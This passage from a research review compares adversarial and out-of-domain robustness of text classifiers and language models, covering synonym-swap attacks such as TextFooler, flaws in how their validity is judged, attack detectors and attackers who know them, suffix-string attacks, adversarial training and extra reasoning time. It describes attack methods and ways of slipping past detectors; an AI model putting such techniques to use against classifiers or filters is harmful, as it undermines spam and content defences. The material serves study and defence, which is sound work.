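The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this favours the attacks, because a reader who accepts several changes one at a time may reject them together. But it could also count against the attacks if good swaps cluster in certain texts. If workers accepted 48% of the swaps in half of the texts and none in the rest, the average would still be 24%, but about 12% of two-word attacks would be valid, double the formula's figure. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain. The direct ratings are firmer evidence, and workers did not clearly accept even a quarter of any attack's swaps.

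Ratings also depend on the instructions. In a trial run, many workers accepted "bad" as a replacement for "good", so Hauser and colleagues added a note that the question was about meaning, not whether both words fit the sentence.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, used WordNet instead of human judges to check the replacement words. WordNet groups synonyms by sense. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means "express a good opinion of", and its synonym is "commend". "Urge" is a synonym only when "recommend" means pushing for something. The PWWS attack ignores this distinction. Of 26,600 words that it swapped in news items, 20.2% were replaced with a synonym for the right sense and 75.4% with a synonym for a different sense.

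Chiang and Lee also examined how TextFooler finds candidate replacements. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense according to WordNet, and 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the same word. This standard is probably too strict, since people may accept a replacement that WordNet does not list, and nobody rated those 27 words.

### Why the automatic checks miss bad edits

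TextFooler and similar attacks use filters to reject bad replacements, but Chiang and Lee found that the filters work poorly. Word-vector similarity barely distinguished synonyms that matched the word's sense in context from those that didn't, and it tended to rank inflected forms of the original word above true synonyms. Sentence encoders gave high similarity scores to any two sentences that differed in only a few words, and swapping in antonyms lowered the score about as little as swapping in synonyms.

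Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's sentence check compared each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so the meaning could drift a little with every swap. When they made the check use the original, with the same threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

Later work suggests that the problem is general. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) surveyed 378 people on more than 3,000 texts, including the output of nine attacks, and found that the edits changed how people understood the texts. *LBA* (2026), an attack paper, used OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o to score how well five attacks on BERT preserved meaning. The scores ranged from 61% to 66% on MR and from 73% to 87% on AG News.

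### Changed meaning and changed labels

An edit can change the meaning of a sentence without changing its correct label. "I highly urge it" is odd English, but most people would still call the review positive. In topic classification, a news story about a football match stays a sports story after many bad word swaps. Hauser and colleagues, like Chiang and Lee, judged the meaning of words, so their figures do not measure how often an attack changed the correct label.

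When people judge labels instead, the share of bad examples is smaller and varies by task. In a check by Gupta and colleagues, a human labeller found that 12% of TextFooler's altered AG News items and 35% of its altered MultiNLI pairs were invalid, meaning incomprehensible or hard to assign to a single label. A single word often decides whether one sentence follows from another, whereas a topic label depends on many words.

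Which edits a test should count also depends on the attacker. Morris and colleagues point out that a plagiarist trying to fool a detector needs grammatical text, while someone distributing an illegal PDF may not care if readers notice the changes. A spammer needs only a message that still sells the product. Some of the edits that Hauser's workers rejected would be good enough for a spammer, so a test that excludes them would overstate how well a spam filter resists attack.

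### Which test sets still challenge models

Gupta and colleagues examined the tests on new text as well as the attacks. They collected the pairs of training and test sets used in 177 publications from 2020 to 2022 and kept 101 of the pairs. They fine-tuned 19 models from the RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2, OPT and T5 families, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters.

A pair counted as no longer challenging if at least one model scored above 90% in-domain and lost at most three points on the new source. Fourteen pairs met this standard. For example, T5 with 11 billion parameters, trained on SST-2, scored 96.0% on SST-2, 97.5% on Yelp and 95.7% on Amazon reviews. Requiring only one of 19 models to succeed is a generous standard, but in most of the 14 pairs a small model also met it.

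Many natural shifts still caused large losses in performance, including almost all the dataset pairs for checking factual claims and recognising paraphrases. Models trained on MultiNLI did well on SNLI but poorly on DNLI, an inference dataset built from dialogue. Testing only on the 14 easy pairs therefore makes fine-tuned classifiers look more robust to new text than they are.

Challenge sets gave equally mixed results. The next table shows the best challenge-set score by any model with in-domain accuracy of at least 85%, and the loss, which is that model's in-domain accuracy minus its challenge-set score. A negative loss means the model did better on the challenge set.

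| Challenge set | Best accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews edited to change the label | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| HANS, hypothesis built from the premise's words | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| HANS, hypothesis copied from part of the premise | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 66.0 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| PAWS-QQP, question pairs with scrambled words | 50.9 | 42.2 |

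Sentiment classifiers passed their challenge sets, while models for inference and paraphrase failed many of theirs.

### A corrected attack success rate

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) had already proposed a "real" attack success rate to account for edits that change the meaning. Gupta and colleagues went further and counted an attack as successful only if the edit also escaped a detector. Let $y^*(x')$ be the correct label of an edited text $x'$, and let $D(x')$ be the detector's verdict on whether the text is real or an attack. With $C$ again the set of texts that the classifier labels correctly, the corrected rate is

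$$\text{ASR}_{\text{corr}}(f) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbb{1}\big[f(A(x)) \neq y,\; y^*(A(x)) = y,\; D(A(x)) = \text{real}\big].$$

A detector that flagged every text would bring this rate to zero, so Gupta and colleagues also report the share of ordinary texts that the detector wrongly flags. That share was 6.6% on MultiNLI and 0.8% on AG News.

The detector was BERT, fine-tuned on ordinary training texts and TextFooler's altered versions of them. All 19 models were then attacked with TextFooler, BAE, PWWS, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, which misspells words. TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL on MultiNLI fell from 94.9% on the usual measure to 6% on the corrected one.

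The corrected figure of 6% comes from a sample of 100 texts. That result is compatible with a true rate between roughly 2% and 13%, and even 13% is too low for chance to explain the fall.

The labels are a larger source of doubt. GPT-4 supplied the reference labels for the edited texts, and Gupta and colleagues estimate that it was wrong 10% to 20% of the time. As a check, one of them also labeled examples, and agreed with GPT-4 on 80.0% of TextFooler's MultiNLI examples, counting only those the researcher could label, and on 98.9% of the AG News examples.

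GPT-4's errors tend to make the attacks look worse than they are, because an edit that preserves the true label is counted as changing it if GPT-4 mislabels the text. On MultiNLI, about 40% of TextFooler's edits appeared to change the label. If GPT-4 mislabelled 15% of the texts whose label had not changed and caught every real change, the true share would be about 29%.

Even the uncorrected 40% leaves most of the fall unexplained. TextFooler fooled GPT2-XL on 94.9% of the texts. If it changed the correct label of 40%, it fooled the model without changing the label on between 55% and 60%. The detector accounts for the rest of the fall, to 6%, by catching about nine in ten of these valid attacks. If the detector caught invalid attacks at the same rate, it alone would have reduced the success rate to about 10%. These figures are approximate because the 40% is an average over the 19 models.

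The 6% figure therefore applies to a classifier protected by a detector. Without the detector, GPT2-XL still mislabelled more than half of the texts after edits that GPT-4 judged to preserve the label. That is much less than 94.9%, but far more than the accuracy a fine-tuned inference model loses when tested on a new MultiNLI genre.

### Detectors and the attackers who know about them

The detector had an unusual advantage against TextFooler because it was trained on TextFooler's own edits. On MultiNLI it caught 40% to 84% of the edits from attacks it had not trained on, except for BAE, whose edits it caught less often. On AG News it caught over 75% of the edits from every attack except BAE.

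None of the five attacks tried to avoid the detector. An attacker who could query the whole system would keep searching for an edit that both changed the label and passed as real, but Gupta and colleagues did not run such an attack. BAE often got past the detector without trying to, so a deliberate search would probably succeed more often.

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their defence. They trained BERT on texts with randomly replaced words, then had it classify eight randomly reworded copies of each input and combined the results. TextFooler's success rate on AG News fell from 85.0% to 3.9%. But they applied the rewording step to attacks that TextFooler had already found against the classifier, and left open how well an attack on the complete system would work. They expect such an attack to remain difficult, because random rewording makes it harder for the attacker to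 find the words that matter.

Newer detectors need less knowledge of the attack. *RTD-Guard* uses the part of ELECTRA that learns during pretraining to spot words another model has replaced. It hides the most suspicious words in a text and measures how much the classifier's confidence in the label it first gave changes. A large change suggests an attack, because an altered text usually fools a classifier through only a few carefully chosen words. The method needs two queries to the classifier and no adversarial examples for training. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) also hides important words, but measures how far the classifier's internal vectors for the text move.

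Attacks are easier to detect when the replacement words are rare. Hauser and colleagues found that on AG News, the typical word TextFooler replaced appeared 736 times in the training data, while the typical replacement appeared 18 times. *RTD-Guard* reviews an older detector that replaces rare words with common synonyms, but this detector works less well against attacks that use common words. An attacker who knew about such a detector could restrict the search to common words.

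*RTD-Guard* assumes that the attacker can only query the classifier. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) instead assumes that attackers know the details of the detector in use. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public. The paper's word-level attack is TFAdjusted. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a different threat, edits that trigger the attack detector while the classifier's label stays correct. An attacker could use such edits to make a detector so unreliable that its operators stop trusting it.

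### Test sets built from one model's errors

A test set can also mislead if its builders choose examples because a particular model gets them wrong. Suppose two models each mislabel 10 of 100 ordinary examples, including four that both mislabel. On a test set made of the first model's errors, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 60%, although they are equally accurate. A set built from the second model's errors would reverse the result.

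Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to test sets made of examples selected because an existing model gets them wrong. A developer can top the ranking with a model that makes different errors rather than fewer, perhaps by avoiding the pretraining data of the model used to select the examples. Selection also removes examples of skills that the original model has mastered, so the test no longer covers the whole task and cannot show when a new model lacks those skills. Bowman and Dahl recommend larger and more carefully labelled samples of the task, and would keep adversarial testing for occasional competitions that compare how hard several systems are to fool.

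Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the effect with 18 pretrained models. They used each in turn to filter the test sets of MultiNLI, SNLI and two commonsense question datasets. To do this, they turned every example into a vector using a partly fine-tuned version of the model, trained many simple classifiers on those vectors, and removed the test examples that most of the classifiers labelled correctly. They then fully fine-tuned all 18 models and scored them on the remaining examples.

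The filtered sets were harder for almost all models. Most scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa. Guessing would score about 33%. The models' ranking also depended on the filter. When Phang and colleagues filtered with the same pretrained model they were testing, that model's rank never rose, and it fell by several places for all but the weakest models.

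Some of that instability is expected, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few examples can change the ranking. But stronger filters also left more examples whose labels the original annotators had disagreed on, so the comparison between models came to depend on the most disputed part of the data. Those examples may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and scoring models against a single label does not show which.

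Phang and colleagues found a similar but less certain pattern in Adversarial NLI. In rounds 2 and 3, crowd workers had tried to fool RoBERTa Large, which scored well below chance on those rounds. Most other models scored at about chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. The examples are therefore hard in general, but RoBERTa's even lower scores come at least partly from choosing examples that fooled it. Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion, because only two of the 18 models were used in the data collection.

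The same caution applies to AdvGLUE, because many of its examples were kept for having fooled BERT and RoBERTa. It does not apply to an ordinary TextFooler attack, which searches for new edits against each model.

### Errors that remain after the corrections

Stricter tests still find valid edits that change a classifier's label. TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's label went from negative to positive. No reader would change the label because of that edit. A success rate of 5% to 15% under such strict rules is a serious weakness for a classifier that faces determined attackers.

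TFAdjusted's success rate also underestimates what valid edits can do. A genetic search under the same rules raised the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 12.0%, with about 160 times as many queries. The rules also exclude many good edits, since Hauser's workers accepted some swaps well below the 0.9 threshold. Chiang and Lee found that the edits that pass the rules are often inflected forms, such as a verb in the wrong tense, because the similarity filter favours them and the grammar checker misses many errors. TFAdjusted therefore gives little evidence of how BERT handles a fluent paraphrase.

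Human checking does not remove the problem either. DeBERTa mislabelled about a third of the TextFooler edits in AdvGLUE that annotators had accepted, even though it played no part in choosing the examples. The way the examples were selected may still account for some of those errors.

Attacks that use typing errors produce fewer invalid examples. Gupta's human labeller judged only 4% of DeepWordBug's AG News examples and 17% of its MultiNLI examples invalid. The misspellings still fooled the models, though the corrected success rate was 51.5 points below the usual one on MultiNLI and 20.3 points below it on AG News. The detector helps to explain that fall. Simple clean-up of the text might also help against these attacks. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested programs that detect AI-written text and found that removing invisible characters, collapsing repeated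 spaces and replacing look-alike letters restored nearly all of the lost performance. Synonym swaps remained effective and could not be undone.

The most convincing reply to the critics comes from tests that were neither generated by an automatic attack nor chosen because a model got them wrong. Gupta and colleagues used CheckList, a method in which people write simple tests of the skills a task requires, such as handling negation or recognising synonyms. Their models for detecting duplicate questions all scored above 89% on the ordinary test set, but some scored as low as 51% on the 53 CheckList tests. No model exceeded 60% on seven of the tests. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on some tests larger models did worse.

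They also used contrast sets, in which experts make small changes to a test example, often so that the correct label changes. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every version right. Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, had much higher accuracy on the original examples than consistency on the sets, except on IMDb reviews. Part of that gap is expected, because a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four examples in a set right only 66% of the time. But on several datasets, accuracy on ordinary examples had risen without a matching rise in consistency, which suggests that models still have difficulty with these small changes.

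### Definitions of robustness suited to language

Some of the difficulty comes from using a definition of robustness that researchers designed for images. A small amount of noise leaves a photograph looking the same, but any change to a text is visible and may change its meaning. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object to both common versions of the definition. One version requires a stable output for every vector near a word's vector, which includes countless vectors that correspond to no word. The other requires it only for nearby words, which excludes most rewordings, so a model that handles "the film was nice" as well as "the movie was good" might still fail on "an enjoyable thriller".

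They propose semantic robustness, which they define through linguistic rules. A rule takes a text and generates variations of it that exhibit some feature of language, such as negation. The variations may be longer or shorter than the original, and the correct label may change. From "the movie was good", a negation rule could generate "the movie was not good" and "a bad film". An ideal judge, in practice a person or a careful template, rejects any text that no longer fits the task. If $p$ is the model's performance on the task and $p'$ its performance on the generated texts $S'$, the model is robust to the rule within a tolerance $\tau$ when

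$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim S'}[p'] \ge p - \tau.$$

This definition deals with the problem of invalid edits because each generated text needs a correct label. It also replaces the attacker's worst case with an average, which makes semantic robustness more like out-of-domain accuracy than accuracy under attack. An average suits someone testing whether a classifier understands negation, but someone running a spam filter still needs to know the worst case among messages that would work on a human reader.

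## Whether newer and larger models improve on both measures

RoBERTa shares BERT's design and differs mainly in its pretraining, so comparing the two helps test whether both kinds of robustness have the same cause. RoBERTa beat BERT on every new source of text that Yoo and Qi tried, but some attacks fooled it more often than BERT and others less often. Much larger models show a similar pattern, and their gains under attack depend on the task and the attack.

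### BERT against RoBERTa

Yoo and Qi fine-tuned both models on four datasets, three times each with different random seeds. These ordinarily trained classifiers were the baselines for their work on adversarial training. The comparison is unusually clean because one team measured both kinds of robustness on the same classifiers. They tried each attack on 1,000 test texts, including A2T, their own stricter attack. The table shows percentages.

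| Training source → new source | Model | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | TextFooler success | A2T success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → Yelp | BERT | 94.0 | 92.1 | 85.0 | 42.9 |
| | RoBERTa | 95.3 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 34.3 |
| Yelp → IMDb | BERT | 96.3 | 88.3 | 55.9 | 25.4 |
| | RoBERTa | 97.3 | 91.9 | 74.5 | 19.9 |
| MR → Yelp | BERT | 85.4 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 20.9 |
| | RoBERTa | 87.5 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 18.6 |
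| SNLI → MultiNLI | BERT | 90.3 | 73.3 | 97.5 | 53.3 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.6 | 77.7 | 96.7 | 48.4 |

RoBERTa beats BERT by 2.0 to 4.3 points on new text, mostly because it is more accurate in general. For each pair of sources, RoBERTa lies only 0.3 to 1.4 points above a trend line drawn through BERT's result with a slope of 1 on the logit scale, so its effective robustness relative to BERT is small.

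TextFooler fooled RoBERTa more often than BERT on all three sentiment datasets. Under this attack, RoBERTa's accuracy was about 5% on IMDb and 25% on Yelp, while BERT's was 14% and 42%. A2T fooled BERT more often than RoBERTa on all four datasets, and on IMDb it left RoBERTa with 63% accuracy and BERT with 54%.

Yoo and Qi also ran four other attacks. Like TextFooler, BAE and PWWS fooled RoBERTa more often on the sentiment datasets and about equally often on SNLI. A2T-MLM, a version of A2T that takes its replacement words from BERT, fooled RoBERTa more often on all four datasets. PSO, which takes its replacements from HowNet, a database of word meanings, fooled it less often on three. RoBERTa was easier to fool in 14 of the 24 combinations of attack and dataset.

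Yoo and Qi suspect that invalid edits explain why BERT looks more robust than RoBERTa under A2T-MLM. The attack proposes words that are likely in the context, but these can reverse the meaning. If it changes "a good film" to "a bad film", a classifier that now answers "negative" is right, but the test counts an error. A classifier that misses the change keeps its old answer and looks robust. RoBERTa labels unfamiliar text more accurately than BERT, so more of its correct answers would be counted as errors.

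They did not have people label the edits to check this explanation, which fits TextFooler less well. A few word swaps seldom turn praise into criticism in an IMDb review, which often runs to a few hundred words, but one swap can be enough in MR's single sentences. If invalid edits were the main cause, the gap between the models should be largest on MR, but it was 2.8 points there, 10.2 on IMDb and 18.6 on Yelp. Success rates above 90% on MR limited how large the gap could be there, but the large differences on long reviews still suggest that some of RoBERTa's extra vulnerability to TextFooler is real.

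### Classifiers of very different sizes

RoBERTa and BERT differ more in pretraining than in size. To isolate the effect of size, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used two families of open models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on up to 18 trillion tokens.

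The team fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples per task. Two of the six tasks were ordinary text classification, detecting spam emails and classifying IMDb reviews. Two others involved picking the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot conversations. The last two, used only with the Pythia models, were mechanical checks of whether two passwords matched and whether one word was longer than another.

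The attacks used an automatic search to find a short string that would change the classifier's prediction when added to the end of the text. Unlike synonym swaps, this leaves the original text intact, so the original label almost always stays correct, as the team confirmed by checking a sample. The added string is also usually gibberish that a reader would notice at once, whereas synonym swaps are supposed to pass as normal writing. The experiment therefore avoids most of the doubts about invalid edits, but it tests whether irrelevant additions can sway a classifier and gives little evidence of how well the classifier copes with rewording.

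Size helped most on IMDb, where the strongest attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost 100% of the time and the largest less than 20% of the time. The trend was unreliable on spam, where a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference on the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size gave some protection on the IMDb and harmlessness tasks, none on spam, and no clear benefit on helpfulness.

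These success rates can be compared between models on the same task but not between tasks, because Howe and colleagues ran different amounts of search. They used ten rounds on IMDb, spam and password matching and two rounds on the other tasks, to keep the results away from 0% and 100%.

Higher accuracy on ordinary text does not explain the pattern. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, accuracy rose from 86.1% to 95.5% on IMDb and from 87.6% to 96.0% on word length. These gains are almost equal, yet robustness improved greatly on one task and not on the other. On spam, the smallest model already scored 98.0%, so there was little accuracy left to gain.

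Larger models did usually cost more to attack. For an attacker who spends computing power $\kappa$, the team fitted the success rate $\rho$ with the formula

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^b \kappa^a,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each combination of model, task and attack. Doubling the attacker's computing power multiplies the odds of success by $2^a$. Larger models often had a smaller $a$, so each doubling gained the attacker less, but on word length size made little difference to $a$ under the strongest attack. Each step of the search also costs more on a larger model, because the attack has to run the model to see the effect of a change. The number of steps needed rose with size for Pythia but stayed about the same for Qwen2.5.

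Howe and colleagues suggest that the heavy pretraining of every Qwen2.5 model and the smaller range of sizes may have narrowed the differences between sizes. They also cite Yang, Meng, Zheng and Wattenhofer (2024), which found some improvement with size under a word-substitution attack.

None of these experiments tested a classifier on ordinary text from a new source. Earlier comparisons of fine-tuned models, such as *GLUE-X*, did, and they found that larger models did slightly better. Larger fine-tuned classifiers thus appear to have a small, fairly consistent advantage on new kinds of text and a larger but inconsistent one under attack.

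### Size and adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then tested whether larger classifiers are easier to train against attacks. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 altered texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. They strengthened the search for attacks from round to round because the models otherwise became too hard to fool.

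On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text from the same source usually stayed level or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computing power overall because each round used more. Models that started with an advantage kept it, but the training did not widen the gap between large and small models.

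Size mattered more when the attack changed after training. Pythia models were trained against strings at the end of a spam email, then attacked with strings inserted nine-tenths of the way through. Large models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the strings moved to the beginning of the email, no model was reliably protected. Size therefore helped classifiers extend their defence to a similar attack, which is some support for a link between generalization and resistance to attack, though the experiment did not test new kinds of ordinary text.

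Small models gained more than large ones, however, when Howe and colleagues trained against a weak attack that used randomly chosen strings and tested with the strongest search. The attack's success rate on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. The researchers suspect that small models learned a simple lesson from any unexpected ending, while large models had already learned it and needed harder examples to improve.

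The team also compared the computing power used for attack and defence. Let $D$ be the computing power used in adversarial training and $A$ the computing power an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate on a single text. For a model of fixed size, $A$ grew roughly as $D^s$, with $s$ below 1 at every size tested. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling $D$ would raise $A$ by only 41%. The attacker could therefore keep up by increasing computing power by a smaller percentage than the defender.

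Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, because attackers needed more computing power for the same amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues conclude that defence could eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing and the trend continues, but this extrapolates from two model families and a few attacks. The exponent also doesn't reflect that a defender trains the model once, while an attacker who searches for a new string has to repeat the search for each text. A company running a spam filter might therefore find a defence practical even if it looks unfavourable on the graph.

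### Chat models on both kinds of test

*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* tested ten models on both adversarial examples and recent text from unusual sources. Most models received each text with an instruction and no solved examples. For natural language inference, it used versions of DeBERTa and BART (another pretrained transformer) already fine-tuned on that task.

The adversarial tests were the 576 examples in AdvGLUE's public development set and the 1,200 examples in the third round of Adversarial NLI. The new text consisted of 331 product reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, and 100 patient records from DDXPlus, which a model had to match to one of 50 diagnoses. The team chose these two collections because they appeared in 2022, after ChatGPT's main training data ended.

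The next table shows six of the ten models, with parameter counts from the paper. The AdvGLUE column is a simple average of the error rates on its five tasks. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a model overuses a label or misses cases of it.

| Model | Parameters | AdvGLUE error (%) | Adversarial NLI error (%) | Flipkart F1 | DDXPlus F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa Large | 435 million | 55.6 | 69.3 | 60.6 | 4.5 |
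| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | 51.0 | 68.6 | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| OPT | 66 billion | 54.5 | 58.3 | 44.5 | 0.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | 175 billion | 42.0 | 68.8 | 57.5 | 18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | 43.5 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT | 175 billion | 29.9 | 55.3 | 60.6 | 20.2 |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 53.3% on AdvGLUE and 66.7% on Adversarial NLI, so several of these models did no better than chance. ChatGPT did best on every adversarial task. But its 44.7% accuracy on Adversarial NLI was about the same as the 44.4% RoBERTa reached in 2019 after training on the crowd workers' examples.

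The paper calls the adversarial figures attack success rates, but they are error rates. ChatGPT's 18.0% on question pairs, for instance, is 14 errors in 78 examples. The team did not test the models on the unaltered versions, so the figures cannot show how much the edits reduced accuracy. A low rate could simply mean that a model is good at the task.

DeBERTa and ChatGPT tied on the Flipkart reviews, but DeBERTa's error rate on AdvGLUE was almost twice ChatGPT's. Models that do equally well on new reviews can therefore differ greatly under attack. DDXPlus is a weaker test of natural shift, because diagnosing patients is different from any task the smaller models had learned, and 100 records is only about two per diagnosis.

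The study also provides little evidence about the effect of size. Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, had a lower average error on AdvGLUE than OPT, with 66 billion. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, have identical scores in seven of the eight results columns. The two models may have given the same answer to nearly every question, or someone may have copied a row by mistake. Either way, the matching scores aren't evidence that size doesn't matter. The models that did best on AdvGLUE had been trained to follow instructions, and that training may matter more than size.

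### A correlation from a few data points

*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) measured the relationship directly. It tested Meta's Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral's Mixtral, with about 45 billion. The adversarial tests were PromptRobust, which changes the wording of the instruction but not the review, and AdvGLUE++, a later collection of word-level attacks on GLUE texts. The new kinds of text again came from Flipkart and DDXPlus.

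The correlations it reported (none in the smallest model, negative in the next, positive in Mixtral) are each the slope of a line through one model's scores with different prompting methods, so they do not compare models with one another. In one method, the model finds and removes suspicious wording before it answers. In the other, it rewrites the input in the style of some examples. A positive slope means that a method that raised the model's adversarial scores also tended to raise its scores on new text.

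Each line is fitted to only three or four methods per test. Before fitting it, the team rescaled the scores on each test so that the worst method counted as 0 and the best as 1. A half-point gap between the worst and best methods, which could be chance, therefore counts as much as a 20-point gap. The samples are also small. The difference between the two Llama models on Flipkart, for example, is 13 reviews out of 300.

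A single test can also determine whether the correlation is positive or negative. For the larger Llama model, cleaning the wording cut accuracy on PromptRobust from 77.4% to 58.3% but raised it on Flipkart from 75.7% to 80.5%. The team acknowledges that the PromptRobust drop strongly influenced the negative correlation. The result for the smaller Llama model probably contains an error. The paper lists the model's accuracy on DDXPlus after rewriting as 60.0% but its average recall as 16.0%, although the two are equal in every other entry for that test. If the lower figure is correct and all four methods were included in the rescaling, the unaided model's rescaled score on that test rises from 0.16 to 0.82.

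The unaided scores are better evidence of the effect of size, though the study does not emphasise them. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | PromptRobust | AdvGLUE++ | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 70.7 | 44.1 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 77.4 | 50.0 | 75.7 | 21.0 |
| Mixtral | 80.2 | 49.6 | 80.7 | 37.0 |

Larger models did better on both tests of new text and on PromptRobust, but on AdvGLUE++ Mixtral scored no higher than a model less than a third of its size. The comparison covers only three models from two developers, so another factor, such as better training data, could explain why scores on new text and under adversarial attack rose together. On the inference part of AdvGLUE++, the smallest model's accuracy was 18% and Mixtral's was 28%, both below the 33% expected from guessing.

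### Scores since 2025

The newer evaluations are mostly large collections of safety tests that include AdvGLUE as one component. *aiXamine* tested more than 50 models in 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-3. It found GPT-4o susceptible to adversarial attacks, with altered inference problems a particular weak point. Open models sometimes matched or beat commercial ones on its test of altered writing styles, so a model that is weaker overall can do well on one kind of robustness.

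On the third round of Adversarial NLI, the open-weight models that Perez, Gabín and Parapar tested in 2026 scored no higher than 67 out of 100, compared with ChatGPT's accuracy of 44.7% in 2023. That is a small improvement for a test that crowd workers completed in 2019. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025), which used 2,000 Adversarial NLI problems to study background knowledge, also warns that high scores do not guarantee that a model has learned the relationship between the two sentences in each problem.

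A weakness of all the AdvGLUE figures is that none comes from a new attack on the model being tested. aiXamine's AdvGLUE component has 576 examples, the same number as the public development set. Its AdvGLUE++ component has 38,054, which researchers generated by attacking three chat models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. Another model may therefore score well on AdvGLUE++ only because it makes different mistakes from those three.

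*Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, tries to separate robustness from general accuracy by testing each model on the original and altered versions of a text and reporting the drop in accuracy. This measure can mislead if used alone. A model that falls from 80% to 62% has a smaller drop than one that falls from 95% to 75%, but it is less accurate on both versions, and a model that guesses at random has no drop. The measure also can't be used with Adversarial NLI, whose examples have no unaltered originals.

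### More time to reason

Since late 2024, developers have also improved models by letting them reason at length before answering. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this helps against attacks. They varied how much two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned, without training either model against the attacks.

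When the correct answer was unambiguous, more reasoning usually lowered the attack's success rate, often almost to zero. In one set of tasks, the models solved arithmetic problems while an adversary controlled a passage that they had been told to ignore. Results were mixed on tasks where people disagree about the right response, such as judging whether an answer breaks a content policy, because attackers could find loopholes in the rules. In some cases, small initial increases in reasoning made attacks more successful, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning to follow an attacker's instructions.

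Labelling a review is closer to the unambiguous tasks, so the result is encouraging for classification. But Zaremba and colleagues did not use AdvGLUE, Adversarial NLI or a synonym attack on text, and their closest test was image classification. Reasoning might help a model ignore an irrelevant addition without helping it recognise that "faultless services" is praise.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the attacker could see the intermediate reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust. An operator who publishes a classifier's reasoning, for example to explain its decisions to users, may therefore make the classifier less robust.

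Extra reasoning also seems to help some models more than others. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that it helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. On this account, models that are already robust gain the most, because they can apply what they have learned to the altered input. The paper found that less robust models also began to benefit when the researchers kept the attacked inputs closer to familiar data. This is one of the few recent results that connect the two kinds of robustness, since it treats resistance to attack partly as the ability to handle unfamiliar input. However, it covers instructions and images, not the labelling of ordinary text from a new source.

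Reasoning models have not done better in every setting. They had no consistent advantage in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which attacked ten models that grade other models' output, a task close to text classification. JudgeLM, a specialised grader with 13 billion parameters, had the lowest average attack success rate, while GPT-4o did best on another measure.

### Robustness, accuracy or familiarity

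A higher score on an adversarial test can come from greater resistance to the edits, greater skill at the task, or earlier exposure to the test items. Skill clearly contributes, since a model cannot resist an attack on a question it would get wrong anyway. But a more skilled model is not always more resistant. RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT on all four of Yoo and Qi's datasets, yet TextFooler's attacks succeeded more often against RoBERTa on three of them.

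It is harder to rule out that a model saw the test examples during training. AdvGLUE's development examples have been public, with their labels, since 2021, and Adversarial NLI since 2019, so a model trained on a later crawl of the web may have seen both. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* acknowledges a milder form of this problem with its new text, because product reviews and medical questions are common online even if those particular collections were new. Recalling the answers to adversarial examples would not help a model against a new attacker, who would write different ones.

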